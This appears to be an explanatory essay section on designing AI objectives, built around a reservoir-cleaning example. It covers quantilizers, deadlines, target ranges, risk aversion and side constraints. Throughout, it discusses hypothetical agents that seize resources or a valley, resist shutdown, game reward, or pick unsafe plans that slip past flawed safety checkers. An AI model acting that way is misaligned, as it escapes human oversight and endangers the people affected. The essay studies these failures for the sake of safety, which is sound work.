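Suppose the reservoir's operators might take any of 1,000 equally likely actions, which leave amounts of contaminant spread evenly from zero to just under 100 grams. Only draining the reservoir leaves none, and it does 1,000 units of harm to the town. The other actions do no harm.

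| Who chooses | Chance of draining the reservoir | Expected harm | Average contaminant left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.1 per cent | 1 | About 50 grams |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1 per cent | 10 | About 5 grams |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10 per cent | 100 | About 0.5 grams |
| Minimiser | 100 per cent | 1,000 | 0 |

The quantilizers do exactly as much harm as the bound allows, because the one harmful action ranks first. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even if you can't tell which apple is bad. It also raises the questions of how to estimate the expected harm and how much risk to accept, which the bound doesn't answer.

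For objectives whose best outcome is an empty world, a quantilizer's most valuable feature is that it never takes an action that has zero probability in its base distribution. If no operator would ever kill everyone, a quantilizer based on operators won't either, however well that would score. For the same reason, it is unlikely to follow Armstrong's route and hand its decisions to a maximiser. If operators would kill everyone once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000. But it also can't use a brilliant method that no operator would have tried.

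The choice of distribution therefore matters, because Turner and Tadepalli's results on power-seeking also apply to quantilizers if the distribution gives every possible outcome the same weight, including outcomes people would never bring about.

MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated situations. If the choice in the table is repeated daily, operators have about a 31 per cent chance of draining the reservoir within a year, and the 0.1-quantilizer has about a 97 per cent chance. A disaster that requires six particular actions on six days could become up to a million times as likely, because each day's choice can multiply its probability by ten. If the quantilizer instead chooses once among whole plans, the disaster becomes at most ten times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions, treating hidden harm as an unknown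 penalty in the reward, and shows that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

The guarantee depends on hidden effects being mostly bad. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the guarantee disappears if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Suppose the operators sometimes visit the tannery, which leaves more contaminant in the water that day but prevents a disaster. A quantilizer might drop the visits because they score poorly, and only copying the operators would preserve them. Adding a penalty for unusual actions to the utility doesn't give the same protection as quantilizing. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent with such a penalty still settles on one action, and that action might carry all the hidden harm.

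Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the reward described the task badly. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finishing line but was rewarded for being far to the right, and a car trained to maximise that reward stayed on a hill. Quantilizers outperformed reward maximisers on the real task in all three games. They clearly beat simple imitation of human players only in Hopper, the game with a one-legged robot, and only when q was 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation, which means that much of their advantage over maximisers came from the human demonstrations.

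A related method is now used with robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot generates several candidate movements, and a scoring system chooses between them. The more candidates there are, the more likely the system is to have overrated the one with the top score. With 75 candidates, spreading the choice over several high-scoring ones, instead of always taking the top one, raised the rate of safe task completion to about 8 or 9 percentage points above the 43.8 per cent the robot achieved unaided. Spreading the choice too widely lost most of the gain.

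### Deadlines and boundaries

Some objectives leave no time for a takeover. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its mind, invent new technology or turn your atoms into something else first, because each would delay the milk. Gallow doesn't offer this example as a refutation of instrumental convergence, which concerns what agents are likely to do across many goals. But it suggests that designers could protect people by choosing objectives that penalize delay.

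An objective to deliver the milk "as soon as possible" prioritizes speed but doesn't set a time when the task ends. Even after delivering the milk, the AI can't be certain that it did, and if it didn't, it can still improve its score by delivering it now. It could therefore start checking endlessly, like Bostrom's paperclip maker.

A fixed deadline limits how long the agent has a reason to act. Suppose the reservoir agent's whole score depends on how much contaminant is in the water at noon on Friday. Nothing it does on Friday afternoon can change that amount, so it gains nothing from further checks, more laboratories or staying switched on. It might still doubt whether noon has passed, but a good clock takes far fewer resources than sensors all over the planet.

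A deadline of noon on Friday doesn't restrain the agent before then. If the filters are too slow, the agent may drain the reservoir that morning. It will also ignore harm after the deadline, so it could push the contaminant into the surrounding ground, knowing that the contaminant will seep back on Saturday. A short deadline makes slow schemes useless, but it also makes quick, crude ones more attractive. Short deadlines work best when the agent can't do much damage in the time available.

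Many jobs have no deadline, so the designers could instead award a point for each year the water stays below 5 grams. Suppose the agent expects to fail in one year out of a million if it works normally. Seizing the valley would remove that risk, but people might resist and disable the agent, which would then lose all the remaining points. Over N years, a successful takeover gains an average of N/1,000,000 points, while a chance p of defeat loses an average of about pN. The agent therefore seizes the valley only if the chance of defeat is below about one in a million.

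This is the same protection a minimiser has when Q is already close to zero, and it fails in the same circumstances. If the agent expects to fail in one year out of ten, it will accept up to a 10 per cent chance of defeat. A repeated goal also gives the agent a lasting reason to resist shutdown, while the agent with the Friday deadline no longer has a reason to resist by Friday afternoon.

Limiting the objective to one place leaves a similar gap. If only this reservoir counts, the agent has no reason to clean other people's lakes, but it may still have reason to take their filters, since it can use resources from places whose condition doesn't affect its score. The designers would have to restrict where the agent can act or get supplies, as well as where Q counts.

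### Target ranges and things worth keeping

Draining the reservoir scores well because the objective covers the contaminant but not the water. The designers could require the reservoir to hold between 8 and 9 million litres. One reply to Armstrong proposed the same kind of goal for paperclips, with a utility of 1 for any expected number between 8 and 11 and 0 for any other. An agent with this goal wouldn't turn itself into a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many.

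Like a target level, a range removes the destructive shortcut for the thing being measured. But a drought could take the level below 8 million litres and a flood could take it above 9 million, so an agent asked to keep the level within the range for ever still has a reason to control the river, and perhaps the farms that draw water from it.

Adding more requirements narrows the possibilities further. Armstrong replied that an agent with two thresholds is equivalent to an agent with one, because it can require the smaller of the two margins to be positive. If the contaminant passes by 2 units and the water level fails by 1, the combined score is −1. This is formally right, and the agent could still satisfy the combined goal by becoming a maximiser of it. But his correspondent argued, more practically, that people care about hundreds or thousands of things, and the more of them an objective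 includes, the harder it is to meet them all while ruining something it omits. An agent that must keep fish alive can hardly remove the oxygen from the water, even if nobody mentioned oxygen. This protects only things closely connected with something on the list, so a requirement to keep fish alive would do little to protect the tannery's workers.

The designers could also put a positive value on whatever elimination would destroy, like the yearly credit that saved the tannery. If only the existing tannery earns the credit, the agent has no reason to build more. A similar limit would help protect people. An agent that values total happiness may kill everyone to make room for a happier population. An agent that instead loses points whenever a current resident dies gains nothing by replacing them.

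That still gives each resident's life a finite weight. If a death counts as much as 1,000 grams of contaminant, the agent will cause one to prevent 1,001 grams. The designers can increase the weight, but when Q could become astronomically large, as total suffering could, almost any fixed weight will eventually be too low.

### Diminishing returns to resources

Risk aversion makes a gamble for power less attractive to an agent, without requiring a list of what the agent must leave alone. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites people as a precedent for its proposal and suggests that so few of them try to seize global power partly because money and other resources have diminishing returns.

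Some floor-bounded objectives already have this property. If the chance of contamination starts at 1 per cent and each laboratory halves it, the benefit of more laboratories levels off along the same kind of curve that the proposal recommends for money. Rebelling gives the agent an even chance of getting every laboratory in the world or none. Cooperating gives it a 51 per cent chance of getting six laboratories and a 49 per cent chance of getting none. The chance of contamination is 0.5 per cent if the agent rebels and about 0.498 per cent if it cooperates, so it cooperates.

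The floor produces this result only because six laboratories can achieve nearly as much as any larger number could. If the lake held a trillion grams and each machine removed one, the millionth machine would be worth as much as the first, and the agent would gamble to get all of them. An agent that wants to end suffering throughout the universe is closer to this second case, so designers would have to train risk aversion into it separately.

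The level of risk aversion does not have to be exact. The $394 in the proposal's main example is worth about 10 cents a day to an AI that discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a superintelligence. But an AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success when it could have earned $394 with a 51 per cent chance of being paid.

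It is impractical to train an AI on real choices with enormous stakes, so risk aversion learned at small stakes has to carry over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with the language model Qwen3-8B in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained it on low-stakes choices and then asked it about stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe, cooperative option 2.45 per cent of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to about 65 per cent, or about 67 per cent when questions with tied answers were added. Training instead on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 46 per cent.

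That is remarkable generalisation, but a model that still rejects the safe option a third of the time is a weak safeguard. Over ten independent choices, it would almost certainly reject the safe option at least once. Dhoot and colleagues' later training, which used descriptions of a risk-averse character, also didn't clearly reduce the wish for power. On questionnaires, their models' inclination to seek power changed only modestly, and their wish to survive rose in some models and fell in others.

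One reader of the forum version of *Risk-Averse AIs* worried that training might produce AIs that are cautious about everything, including making deals with people. Such an AI might be less likely to rebel, but it might also be unwilling to admit to its developers that its goals were wrong, and that admission is one of the main things developers would hope to get from a deal.

Applying risk aversion to Q would be a mistake if Q could become very large, as with the red paperclips, because it would give large values of Q extra weight. Capping how much any outcome can count against the agent limits that weight. With a cap at 100 grams, a threat to release a trillion grams influences the agent no more than a threat to release 100. But if the agent already expects 100 grams, no outcome can count as worse, so it will take any gamble that might leave less.

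### Rules in place of totals

All these limits still let the agent do anything that improves its score enough. People usually treat some acts as off limits, however good the overall result. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of protecting rights. One is to minimise the total number of violations, which would permit framing an innocent person to calm a mob that would otherwise kill many people. The other is to treat rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including preventing violations.

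Nozick rejected the objective of minimising the total number of rights violations. This objective is floor-bounded because the number can't fall below zero, and it is zero in an empty world. Killing everyone alive would violate billions of rights but prevent all later violations, so an agent with this objective would do it if enough people would otherwise live. A constraint against killing forbids this, even though killing everyone would prevent many more killings.

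In the reservoir example, suppose that diverting contaminated water would poison one farmer and save five people in the town. An agent that minimises poisonings would divert the water, while an agent forbidden to poison anyone would leave it and look for another way to help the five. The second agent could still buy the tannery or persuade the town council to close it, so the constraint blocks one class of methods without removing the agent's wish for influence.

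A constraint is harder to program than to state, because reinforcement learning usually discourages an act by subtracting points for it, which turns the constraint back into a total to be minimized. Suppose an agent loses 1,000 points each time it poisons someone, and expects to poison ten people by accident over the coming decades. It could gain by deliberately poisoning one person now if that prevented the ten accidents. To work as Nozick intended, the rule has to remove poisoning from the options the agent considers now, even if that means it breaks the rule more often later.

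The rule must also cover risks, since almost any act might hurt someone. If it forbids every risk, the agent can't send out a lorry. If it permits any act with less than a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone, the agent can send out a million lorries that each carry a one-in-a-million chance. The chance that at least one person will die is then 63 per cent. Applying the limit to the combined risk of all the deliveries avoids this, but the designers then have to decide which acts to group together and over what period.

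Mogensen and William MacAskill take this difficulty much further in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021). Everyday actions have enormous unforeseeable effects. Sending an inspector to the tannery delays other drivers by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and where they are later. Over centuries, the trip will cause many deaths and prevent many others. Suppose it causes 100 and prevents 100. Someone who adds up harms has no reason to object, but most defenders of constraints hold that the reasons against causing harm are stronger than the reasons to prevent it. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the trip scores −200 + 100 = −100, and the agent should stay still. Almost everything else it could do also scores below zero for the same reason. Mogensen and MacAskill regard this conclusion as absurd.

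An impact penalty can paralyse a capable agent for a similar reason. One way to avoid this is to count only harms that the agent can foresee for particular people. As far as anyone can tell, the trip makes no identifiable driver more likely to die, so it breaks no rule. This approach seems right for a reservoir agent of ordinary ability. It is less reliable for one that can predict far more than people can, because that agent would foresee more and more harms. Mogensen and MacAskill suggest another response, which is to accept a very demanding duty to make the long-run future better. An AI that accepted this duty would no longer be paralysed, but it would have an ambition on the largest possible scale, and constraints were supposed to make such ambitions less dangerous.

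In *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2024), William D'Alessandro argues that AI systems could follow standard versions of deontology (moral views built on duties and constraints) without being especially safe, and that designers should prefer safety where the two conflict. Moderate versions let an agent break a constraint when enough is at stake. That seems sensible for a doctor who must break a promise to save a life, but the exception could apply all the time for an agent that thinks it can prevent trillions of beings from suffering. Strict versions have no such exception, but they are the most prone to paralysis.

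Constraints can still be useful. D'Alessandro argues against the idea that good morals guarantee safety, and designers can choose narrower rules than moral philosophers would accept. For example, "never disable the off switch" is a useful rule for a reservoir agent, even though it is a poor account of ethics. An agent might also dislike seeking power, even when power would help it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that an agent with random preferences is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. But designers don't choose preferences at random, and they can try to train the aversion.

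Some recent work aims for a middle course by penalising harm to individuals relative to a reference action. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the harm rate of an action as the probability that a person ends up worse off than under the reference action. The agent's utility is

R = Y − β × harm rate

where Y is the outcome and β sets how heavily harm counts. In their opening example, four patients each choose between surgery and medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total, 30, but half the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the average harm rate.

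They then applied the method to the records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with one group of drug combinations as the reference. No patient can receive two treatments at once, so estimating the harm rate requires an assumption about how the outcomes of different treatments are related. These are the results under one such assumption.

| Policy | Average outcome | Estimated harm rate |
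|---|---|---|
| Treatment recorded in the data | 3.35 | 38.3 per cent |
| Learned without a penalty | 6.06 | 26.8 per cent |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2 per cent |
| Learned with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5 per cent |

The heavier penalty cut estimated harm by about three-quarters and lowered the average outcome by about a sixth. Under the other assumptions tested, the harm rate with this penalty was between 6.5 and 7.7 per cent.

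For the reservoir, the reference action could be ordinary filtering. If closing a channel would give 900 households cleaner water but dry up the wells of 100 others, an agent that considers only the total would see a large improvement. The harm rate is 10 per cent, so the penalty makes the agent look for another option. Unlike an impact measure that counts every change, this penalty does not count the benefit to the 900 against the action. But it compares outcomes only at the step when the agent acts, so it would not count a well that dries up a year later. A large enough gain in Y also outweighs the penalty, so it limits ordinary trade-offs between people much better than it would limit an agent with astronomical stakes.

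Even an absolute rule needs something to check whether a plan obeys it, and the checker is often another trained system that makes mistakes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls it "safety hacking" when an unsafe output passes a learned safety check. Suppose the reservoir agent's checker wrongly approves one drastic plan in 1,000. If the agent considers ten drastic plans, the checker will probably reject them all. If it considers a million, about a thousand will pass, and the agent will choose one of them if it expects that plan to leave less contaminant than any safe plan.
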